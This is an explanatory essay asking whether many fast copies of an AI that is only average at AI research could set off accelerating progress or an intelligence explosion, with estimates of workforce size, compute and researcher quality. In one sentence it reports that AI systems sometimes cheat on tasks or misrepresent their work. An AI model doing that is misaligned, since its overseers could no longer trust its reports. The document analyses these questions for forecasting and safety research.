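# Could an AI that is only average at research still set off accelerating AI progress?

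## What is the claim, and what does "average at research" mean?

AI research is the science and engineering that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Staff at the few companies that lead the field, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now hand a growing part of this work to AI systems they have already built. If those systems help to build better ones, and the better ones help more, progress could speed up with every round. In the extreme case, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion, years of progress would fit into months or less.

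Most accounts of how AI progress might begin to accelerate involve an AI as good as the best human researchers. Another version of the idea is that a much less capable AI, no better at research than an ordinary professional, might be enough, because a company could run very many copies of it at high speed and around the clock.

### What AI researchers do

A piece of AI research usually begins with a question, such as whether a model would learn more from the same data in a different order. A researcher writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and reads the results, which may be ambiguous or only reveal a bug. The researcher then decides whether to drop the idea, change it, or try it again on a larger model. Some of the field's best-known improvements look like very small changes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, lists a few in "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter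 of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One amounted to rescaling the numbers inside the network, and another to adding a layer's input to its output.

The steps call for different skills. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the work between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas are worth the hardware. The report also ranks the tasks, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and having ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top, with each level apparently harder to automate than the one below. Skill at choosing what is worth pursuing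 and at interpreting the results is called research taste.

All of this requires compute, meaning computing hardware and its use. Companies use compute to train new models, to run experiments, and for inference, which means running finished models. A finished model is software, so a company can load it onto as many chips as it can spare. Each running instance, called a copy, works on its own task. Copies read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word, and the number of tokens a company's chips can produce in a day limits how much work its copies can do.

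Algorithmic progress means better methods, data and code that give more capability from the same compute, and it is already fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a recent estimate that software improvements alone halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months, which is roughly a sixfold reduction in a year. Aschenbrenner's 2024 figure was nearer threefold. Running models also takes less compute as software improves, and a company that learns to run the same model on half the chips can run twice as many copies.

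### Average compared with whom?

"Average" can refer to at least four groups of people, and the claim changes a good deal from one to the next.

The median researcher at a leading company has passed a demanding selection process. They can take a project from question to result with little supervision, but still fall well short of the people behind the largest advances. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought thinks only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. Chan and colleagues put the research staff of the frontier companies in the thousands.

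Someone with a typical doctorate in machine learning can also carry a project through, but may not have worked at the scale of a frontier company. A junior hire can do well-specified tasks quickly but needs others to specify them. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading lab who kept proposing experiments, and a senior colleague who would predict the results and say there was no need to run them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, has imagined AI labour as very fast, nearly free junior hires, which is a different starting point from a workforce of median professionals.

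An AI that is "average at research" is as good as the median professional doing AI research at a leading company. Paraphrasing this as "average intelligence" is misleading, because the median adult cannot do AI research at all. An AI with the all-round abilities of an average person would therefore add next to nothing, however many copies ran.

No real AI matches that person skill for skill, and the differences don't follow the expected pattern of strong coding and weak judgement. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. They also cite an automated pipeline whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than in the main programme. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days, and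 AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done.

So "average" has to describe overall output. An AI is an average researcher if one copy, given the same working time and compute as the median professional, would make about as much progress. Such an AI might write code better than anyone alive but often fail to notice that an experiment answers the wrong question, leaving its overall output average.

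This definition has two problems. An AI that is average overall may be unable to do some necessary step at all, and more copies would not help with that step. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so a thousand copies may all miss the same thing, whereas a thousand average human researchers have different gaps and can cover for one another. A company could reduce the second problem by mixing several models or giving copies different instructions, but probably could not remove it.

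Average ability is also only the starting condition. If the copies succeed, what they build next need not be average.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. **Copies are cheap.** Training a frontier model can take three months or more, but once it exists a company needs only inference compute to run another copy. How far this goes depends on how many AI researchers one company could run, and how fast.

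2. **Many fast copies add up to a large research effort.** Ten thousand copies that think ten times as fast as a person and never stop would put in as many hours of thought as roughly 400,000 people on a forty-hour week. Hours are easy to add up. It is much less clear whether many average researchers can replace a few excellent ones, and how much research anyone can do in parallel.

3. **That effort speeds up algorithmic progress.** It might not, if the copies spend their time waiting for experiment compute, or if people still have to do some part of the research at human speed.

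4. **Better algorithms give more and better copies.** Cheaper inference lets more copies run on the same chips, and cheaper training yields a more capable model from the same chips. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A speed-up sustains itself only if the workforce grows fast enough to outrun that difficulty.

5. **The loop reaches transformative capability**, meaning AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Here the doubt is whether a long run of small improvements gets there or whether transformative AI needs rare ideas. Toner and colleagues record a further disagreement, over whether an AI that excels at AI research would be any good at biology, manufacturing or running a company without costly new data from those fields.

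The research achievements of AI systems so far are relevant mainly to premises 2 and 3. A person can accept premises 1 to 3 but reject premise 4, and would then expect a real acceleration of AI research without an explosion.

### What "exponential" leaves open

AI progress is already roughly exponential, so the "exponential rise" in capability that people often state as the conclusion would not be new. By the estimate above, training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months. The length of task that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024, by Chan and colleagues' reading. Companies have achieved these rates while rapidly adding staff and compute. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim because it means that progress keeps speeding up without growth in either.

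An AI research workforce could change the existing trend in three ways. It could give a one-time speed-up, after which progress returns to roughly its old pace from a more advanced position. It could move progress onto a permanently faster exponential. Or it could make the growth rate keep rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The table gives invented examples of each, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

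| Course of progress | Time per doubling of efficiency | Total gain after 12 months | Total gain after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace continues | 4.5 months | 6× | 14× |
| One-time speed-up | 2.25 months for two doublings, then 4.5 months | 13× | 27× |
| Steady growth at a higher rate | 2.25 months | 40× | 190× |
| Growth whose rate rises | 4.5 months at first, each then three-quarters as long as the last | 14× | 1,060× |

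After a year, the accelerating case has gained about as much as the one-time speed-up and far less than the steady faster exponential, but five months later it has gained more than any other case. Early measurements of total progress could therefore mislead in either direction, so it is better to track how the doubling time changes.

The last row also gives an unrealistic result. Its doubling times add up to 18 months, at which point the formula gives infinite progress. Chan and colleagues make the same criticism of the growth models in this literature, noting that some problems need solving in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. In their model, progress accelerates only when the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1.

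A one-time speed-up could still be very large. Aschenbrenner concedes that growth cannot sustain itself forever, but argues that going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would probably overcome diminishing returns for several more tenfold gains. A government or a competitor might find it hard to distinguish such a speed-up from an explosion while it lasted.

### How the threshold came down

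The idea began with a machine far more capable than an average researcher. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument is that ultraintelligence would be sufficient. It gives no reason to think ultraintelligence is necessary, although many later retellings treat it as a requirement.

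Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a lower threshold. In their account, human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond human ability.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was current and republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI research speeding up gradually, with no single threshold. Researchers delegate a small part of their work to existing models, which makes the next generation a little easier to build. They delegate more to that generation, and the field moves faster each time. The post rejects the two-phase picture in which people do all the research until they build a superintelligence, which then does all of it. The evidence was thin, and the post itself called it anecdotal. One researcher had put off coding tasks for six hours while ChatGPT was down.

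Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quantified this gradual view in a June 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He started from the history of computer chips. While computing power per dollar rose about a million-fold, the industry's research workforce had to grow only about 18-fold, so each doubling of the workforce went with between four and five doublings of computing power per dollar. More computing power does not add human researchers, but if AI did the research, each doubling of computing power would also roughly double the workforce, well over the increase needed to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

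Shulman told Patel that an intelligence explosion would already be well under way by the time AI matched humans in every respect and also had the usual advantages of software, so the explosion "has to start with something weaker than that". He expected companies to use weak systems in bulk. They might run "dumber AIs" thousands of times to equal one worker, take a majority vote among many answers, or have a model generate more practice problems than any human staff could write. He said the sign to look for was AI raising researchers' effective productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. A 100 per cent boost might cut the doubling time for software progress from eight months to four, and the resulting better AI would then give a larger boost. He contrasted this with the fax machine, which perhaps made office workers 0.1 per cent more productive and did not start a similar cycle.

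Shulman's account requires less of each AI copy than the claim about average researchers does. A single copy can be far worse than a median professional, as long as all the copies together contribute about as much as the human staff.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the claim again assumes researchers well above average. He imagined the equivalent of 100 million human researchers working day and night, each a copy of Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most admired researchers. He told readers not to think of them as "junior software engineer interns", which he expected to arrive earlier. In Situational Awareness he also argued that without full automation, human researchers would remain a major bottleneck and algorithmic progress would speed up relatively little. Yet he assumed that returns to adding researchers diminish very steeply, so that a million times more research effort would make progress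 perhaps ten times faster. If returns diminish that steeply for copies of a brilliant researcher, average copies would have a large disadvantage to overcome.

### Who holds which view now

Most of the prominent quantitative work assumes excellent researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a critical threshold at which AI handles the entire development cycle, from framing the question to refining the new system. Forethought's companion piece, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, includes a scenario that starts with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with a larger, faster workforce of "only world-class researchers and engineers" and guesses that it would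 make progress about 20 times as fast as a normal one. These results don't carry over directly to average researchers, because each assumes that researchers become better as well as faster and more numerous.

Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes academics and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also reason mainly about expert-level systems. They judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would need, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also warn that even an extremely large number of "mediocre researchers" may be unable to substitute for one genius.

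One of those co-authors, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, went further on timing in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expected the trend, if anything, to speed up. His 2028 forecast is about full automation, which may require much better than average ability in the hardest parts of the job.

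On the sceptical side, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it once failed, but not so intelligent that it transforms whole fields. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected rapid automation leading to very advanced systems, while others expected an earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to four pictures of research work. In the first, AI multiplies productivity by ever larger factors. In the second, it does so for a while, but the research yields too little to sustain the compounding. In the third, the tasks AI cannot do limit how fast research goes. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new tasks for people. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the question in advance, since each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other.

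For the most detailed study of researchers' own views, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself. Frontier-company staff mostly saw a clear path towards automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers cited their first-hand view of fast progress, and sceptics cited the companies' incentive to exaggerate for investors.

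The headline numbers overstate how convinced the group was. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the experts said automation could lead to an intelligence explosion, but Field and colleagues wrote that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as the natural consequence. Sixteen of the 25 interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth. The sample was also far from random, since ten participants came through personal networks and referrals, and most of those invited did not take part.

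Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. One doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. That is the main worry about a workforce of average researchers, but the study can't show how widely its participants share it. The interviewers' definition covered any AI that could contribute meaningfully to frontier development, so the answers don't distinguish an average AI researcher from a brilliant one.

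## How many AI researchers could one company run, and how fast?

To estimate how many AI researchers a company could run, divide the number of tokens its chips can produce in a day by the number of tokens an AI uses to do one researcher's daily work. In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues do this for OpenAI, whose inference compute they put at around 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. For a day's work they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. That gives:

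10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

Chan and colleagues assume the number of tokens per researcher-day could be about ten times higher or lower, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 essay by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems. The essay's own estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

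Denain, Ho and Sevilla made two estimates of OpenAI's daily token count. For the first, they estimated from press reports that the company had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and ran finished models on about 44 per cent of them. They divided the arithmetic those chips can do in a day by the arithmetic GPT-5 needs for each token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens. For the second, they multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for software that calls the model directly, which gave 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

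The number of tokens in a day's work was harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would let OpenAI run 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such tasks would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which cuts the workforce to between 2.4 million and 24 million. The figure of 7 million blends the two methods. It implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, five times the number Chan and colleagues derived from RE-Bench. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers.

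### Customers, running costs and wasted tokens

Customers already use most of these tokens. Epoch AI's second count consists entirely of customer traffic, so OpenAI would have had to switch off its products to put all 7 million workers on research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says that companies have to recover the cost of training and experiments from their profits on inference. Research copies bring in no revenue while they work. Competition for chips may also get worse. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold, though the demand figure is based on rough proxies.

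A company that expected a large speed-up might still set some chips aside for AI researchers. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a leading company runs its research copies on 6 per cent of its compute. Inference used 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute, so a tenth of that would be a similar share, about 4 per cent of the total.

Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. This assumption is more plausible for an AI that is only average at research, since today's models are closer to that level. But even average ability might require a larger model or much longer reasoning. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.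 The number of AIs that could be run also depends heavily on the model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of memory for AI chips from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many agents the world's AI chips could run. They got tens to hundreds of millions with the most capable models and billions with cheaper ones.

The division counts only the tokens a model writes, but an AI researcher also reads code, logs and its own earlier work. In *Compute as People*, the pseudonymous blogger caseymilkweed quotes a RE-Bench paper's figure of about 29 million tokens read for every 499,000 written. Reading a token takes much less chip time than writing one, but a model works more slowly the more text it has to keep in working memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of two recent types of Nvidia chip could write 20 billion tokens a second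 if each request came with 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000.

caseymilkweed worked from prices, which do include reading, and estimated that half an hour on one H100 buys an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. If that holds, the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI assigned to OpenAI's inference would supply just under 3 million workers. That is well below 20 million but inside both published ranges.

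It is also unclear how much work a token represents. The RE-Bench average covers runs of up to eight hours, but a model may not do eight hours of human work in that time. Spending at technology companies suggests higher token use. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, and it estimates that Meta uses around 1 million per employee per day. Those people are also still doing their own jobs. But the tokens may produce more than one person's daily output, and on some tasks, such as translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take.

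The table applies three less favourable assumptions to the original division, each on top of the last.

| Assumption | Tokens available per day | Tokens per successful researcher-day | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' central estimate | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Each task takes ten times as many tokens | 10 trillion | 5 million | 2 million |
| Half the attempts also fail | 10 trillion | 10 million | 1 million |
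| Research also gets only a tenth of the compute | 1 trillion | 10 million | 100,000 |

The result is a twentieth of the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, because they varied only the tokens per task. It is still about ten times the combined staff of the frontier companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 in 2025, including people who do no research. If the model also cost ten times as much per token, the advantage in numbers would disappear. The third row also understates the harm of failed attempts, because it counts only the wasted tokens, and a wrong result that nobody notices can mislead other researchers.

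A company could probably run several times as many AI researchers as it has human ones, if it had a model that could do the work at roughly today's running costs. The case for millions is much weaker and depends on the company using most of its chips for research.

### More copies or faster copies

The figure of 20 million researchers is an amount of work per day, which a smaller number of fast copies could do. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. A copy running at that speed all day writes about 3 million tokens. If a researcher-day takes 500,000 tokens, that copy does the work of six people, and 3.3 million copies would be enough. But if a researcher-day takes 5 million tokens, the same copy needs 40 hours to do what a person does in eight, even though 35 tokens a second is about four times the speed of human thought. People who claim that AI "thinks" many times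 faster than humans usually compare words per second and ignore how many words each needs to do the same work.

A copy's speed depends largely on how quickly chips can move data from memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips must move the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory to the processors. They can do this once for a whole batch of copies. For Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, Epoch AI calculates that moving the weights takes 0.87 thousandths of a second on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. In theory, a single copy with the rack to itself could write about 1,150 tokens a second. If 870 copies shared the rack, each would write about 770 tokens a second, and their total output would be 580 times that of the single copy. Beyond that point the processors are fully used, so doubling the number of copies halves the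 speed of each.

Real racks are slower than Epoch AI's calculation alone suggests. When Epoch fitted it to measured results, it found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per step, which would by itself limit a copy to 200 tokens a second. Companies can avoid some of this delay by having a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead for the large model to check. With longer documents, of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the processors reach their limit sooner, at about 130 copies.

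A company that wants very fast copies of an AI must either run fewer per rack, which wastes much of the rack's capacity, or buy chips designed for speed. AI 2027 forecast about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, assuming mostly specialised chips and large earlier gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who similarly wrote of "millions of instances" working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

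Speed is worth paying for because one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast is more useful than 30 researchers at ordinary speed. Suppose a problem has ten steps that must be done in order, and each takes a working day of thought. The fast researcher finishes in under three hours, while 30 ordinary researchers still take ten days, with most of them idle. If the work is instead 30 unrelated one-day tasks, the fast researcher and the team both finish in a day. The fast researcher also doesn't have to explain the project to colleagues or merge their changes to the same code.

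This holds only for the thinking. If each step needs a day-long training run, the fast researcher also takes ten days. That is why thought experiments about researchers 30 or 50 times as fast depend heavily on how much of research is spent waiting.

### Other advantages of software workers

A new copy of an AI researcher needs no training period, while a human hire may take months to learn a company's code and habits, after many years of education. A company can also add thousands of copies for a week and then go back to using the chips to serve customers, which no employer can do with people.

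Copies can also share context. When one has spent a day learning how a piece of software fails, the company can give its notes, or the entire record of its work, to a thousand others. Epoch AI suggests that workers who pooled their experience this way could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Sharing has a practical limit at present because a model's weights don't change as it works. What it learns has to fit into the text that each copy reads, and long texts reduce a chip's output more than anything else does. The company could instead train the lesson into a new version of the model, but that takes longer.

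The 20 million already includes the work copies do at night, because the ten trillion tokens cover all 24 hours. Multiplying the workforce by three for night shifts would count those hours twice. Only work on weekends and holidays is extra.

### How fast the workforce grows

The number of AI researchers of a given ability that a company can run depends on how much it spends on inference and how much work each dollar buys. Both are rising, but estimates of the work per dollar vary enormously.

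Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI study which found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate work on the cost of getting a correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. A September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that prices had fallen about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023.

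On a fixed budget, growing the workforce a hundredfold would take about eight months at the fastest of these rates, 22 months at the 13-fold rate and nearly four years at the slowest. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Prices don't show exactly what a company pays to run its own models, because they include profit margins, and some of the fall in prices comes from better chips. The benchmarks also consist mostly of short problems with clear answers. A small, cheap model may match last year's best model on those and still fail at a week-long research project. If so, the supply of usable researchers grows more slowly than the prices suggest.

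Estimates of hardware growth are closer together. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents benefit more from the better memory in new chips because they work with long texts.

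That pace may not last. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, by Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's last new chip generation raised agent capacity per chip about eightfold, while the next should raise it only 2.2-fold. In a test with a real AI model, the newer chip managed only about half the output Epoch AI had calculated.

The leading companies' spending on compute has been growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These companies can expand their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while because other firms still hold most of the chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world can make.

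Growth in a company's potential AI workforce can be estimated by multiplying its growth in inference spending by the fall in prices. Using chip growth instead of spending would count better chips twice, because they are part of why prices fall. If OpenAI's inference budget triples each year and prices fall 13-fold, its potential workforce grows 39-fold a year. The table's pessimistic estimate of 100,000 researchers would become 20 million in about 17 months, or 28 months with the slowest price fall. Most of that growth would happen even if AI did none of the research, because it comes from human engineers and investors' money.

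These rates are for a fixed level of ability, so they apply better to an average researcher than to a brilliant one. The best models are expensive when they first appear, and cheaper ones match them later. By the time a company could afford to run millions of average researchers, it would probably also have a better model, and would have to decide how many of its chips to use for the average ones.

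## Can many average researchers replace a few excellent ones?

Economists who model the growth of knowledge usually answer yes, because of how they count researchers. They measure research labour in "efficiency units". A person of typical productivity supplies one unit, a person twice as productive supplies two, and the model adds everyone up:

total effort = (staff × output per person) + (copies × output per copy)

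The rest of the model depends only on the total, so a hundred people who each supply a tenth of a unit count the same as one person who supplies ten units.

This makes the required quality very low when a company runs as many copies as it might. A company with 2,000 research staff has 2,000 units of effort. If it adds 2 million copies, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, the copies match the staff once each supplies a thousandth of a unit. With only 100,000 copies, each has to supply a fiftieth. The table gives the company's total effort as a multiple of what its staff supply alone.

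| Output of one copy, compared with one member of staff | With 100,000 copies | With 2 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51× | 1,001× |
| A tenth | 6× | 101× |
| A fiftieth | 2× | 21× |
| A thousandth | 1.05× | 2× |

The pace of research would rise by less than this, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. But if the addition is right, an AI could be far worse than average and still make a large difference.

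### Where the addition fails

The efficiency-unit formula treats all research like moving bricks, a job in which fifty weak people can match ten strong ones. It doesn't account for any problems that average researchers can't solve in any number, just as fifty people who can each jump one metre can't clear a two-metre bar.

Some research that seems to require an excellent researcher actually depends on luck, and in those cases numbers help. Suppose an average researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular idea in a year. If two million copies searched independently, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one would find it, although someone would still have to notice that it was good. But if an average researcher has no chance at all, perhaps because the idea depends on seeing how six difficult things fit together, adding copies doesn't help. This possibility underlies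 Chan and colleagues' warning that mediocre researchers in any number may not add up to a genius.

Even without the missing idea, progress speeds up if the copies can keep finding other improvements, but if those soon run out, most of the 2 million copies are wasted.

Tom Davidson of Forethought uses growth models that treat better researchers as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. He accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match one "super-genius", so he asks how many would match someone slightly above average. In his illustration, making researchers one standard deviation more productive has the same effect as tripling their number, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. (A standard deviation measures spread; about one person in six is more than one above the mean.) He then assumes that each further standard deviation brings the same gain.

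This works only if extra copies in the model keep helping without limit, which Davidson says is extremely unrealistic for literal copies. He thinks the error is tolerable because most of the "copies" in his model stand for greater ability, which may keep helping. Someone who uses the same kind of model to argue that an average AI is enough can't use that defence, because all the copies in that argument are literal.

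### What better researchers are worth

The most direct estimate comes from a survey with only eight replies. For *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best people and one where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. Before seeing the replies, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed four times as fast.

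A real company has a mixture of people, so it has less to gain than an all-median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making everyone as good as the best would make it about 2.5 times as fast, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 5. The full gap between an all-median company and an all-best one is 6.25 times, so the real company would then be about 2.5 times as fast as the all-median one. Replacing its staff one for one with median-level copies would therefore slow it to about 40 per cent of its present pace, even before any loss from the copies' shared blind spots.

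Many average AI researchers could replace a few excellent ones, but how many it would take depends on how much each extra researcher adds. The table shows the number needed under four assumptions. The second is Davidson's illustration. The third and fourth come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about what 30 times as many researchers would add at a company that has already sped its researchers up 30 times and is short of experiment compute. The third is their central guess, and the fourth is the low end of their range.

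| Assumed gain from more researchers | Median researchers per member of today's staff | Median researchers per member of an all-best staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pace rises in proportion | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 times as many, 1.5 times the pace | 12 | 140 |
| 30 times as many, 3 times the pace | 17 | 290 |
| 30 times as many, 1.5 times the pace | 2,200 | nearly 5 million |

Under the two middle assumptions, a company would need roughly 24,000 to 34,000 median-level copies to match its 2,000 staff, and 280,000 to 580,000 to match 2,000 of the best researchers. The pessimistic workforce of 100,000 worked out earlier could match the current staff but not 2,000 of the best. Under the last assumption, matching even the current staff would take over 4 million copies. All these figures are extrapolated from guesses about modest increases in staff to very large increases, which nobody has experienced.

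The survey also suggests that much of the difference between median and best researchers lies in experiment selection, which Kokotajlo and Lifland equate with research taste. Respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to it, leaving a factor of about two for everything else, including coding, where AI is strongest. In one breakdown of what superhuman AI researchers would add, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that quantity alone could improve research taste by a factor of 2 to 8, while higher quality could improve it by a factor of 1.5 to 5. But the factors in that breakdown multiplied to a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high.

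### Spending an improvement on ability or on numbers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how a company could split the gain from better algorithms between running more copies of an AI and making each copy better. He measures the gain in effective compute, which is the amount of extra hardware that would have had the same effect. For a tenfold increase, he guesses the company could run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better compared with human professionals. In an alternative version of the estimate, the gain in ability is a 20-fold rise in the rankings, for instance from the 1,000th best person in a profession to the 50th.

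Greenblatt describes these numbers as speculative and bases them partly on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. On those exams, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He meant the numbers to apply to a time when AI has already taken over all AI research, and he expects smaller gains at today's level.

Greenblatt thinks that putting everything into ability would gain the company only 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations instead of 1.2. Many algorithmic advances make a model cheaper or faster without making it more capable, so a company gives up little ability by using them to run more copies. He also suggests that a slow, clever system working with a fast, less clever one may do nearly as well as a system that is both fast and clever. So even after a company has a better model, it might keep its average copies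 and have the better model direct them.

Davidson estimated how much research would speed up if a tenfold increase in effective training compute went into better researchers. His own model implied a speedup of about 4 times. He then recalculated it using Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one, together with Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey. He first used the 2.5-fold gain from upgrading a real company and got 1.5 times. A reader pointed out that he should instead compare a company of all median researchers with one of all the best. Using the 6.25-fold gain from that comparison, he got 2.2 times.

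Whether adding average researchers helps more than improving their ability depends heavily on whether the figure is 4 or 2.2. Davidson noticed that with 2.2 and his other assumptions, doubling effective training compute would help research less than running twice as many copies of the old model. He thought this looked wrong. If it is right, adding copies is better, at least until the returns to extra copies fall further. With his original figure of 4, improving ability is clearly better. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the question, since one comes from a model's assumptions and the other combines eight people's answers with a speculative scaling estimate. Davidson also suspected that the survey understates the value of the very best researchers, because the most able person in a field can find things that nobody else could.

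### How unequal research output is

Data on how much scientists publish outside AI companies go back a century. Alfred Lotka counted each author's entries in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916 and in a list of outstanding contributions to physics, which he included to account for quality as well as volume. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number with one, a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every hundred people who publish once, about 25 publish twice and one publishes ten times. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) connects this to a rule from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors, so in a field of 10,000 people, 100 would write half the papers.

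Later work has cast doubt on the law's precision. Lotka fitted a straight line to a graph with logarithmic scales, and *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) notes that statisticians have since found this method unreliable. The law also does not account for how a person's output changes over a career.

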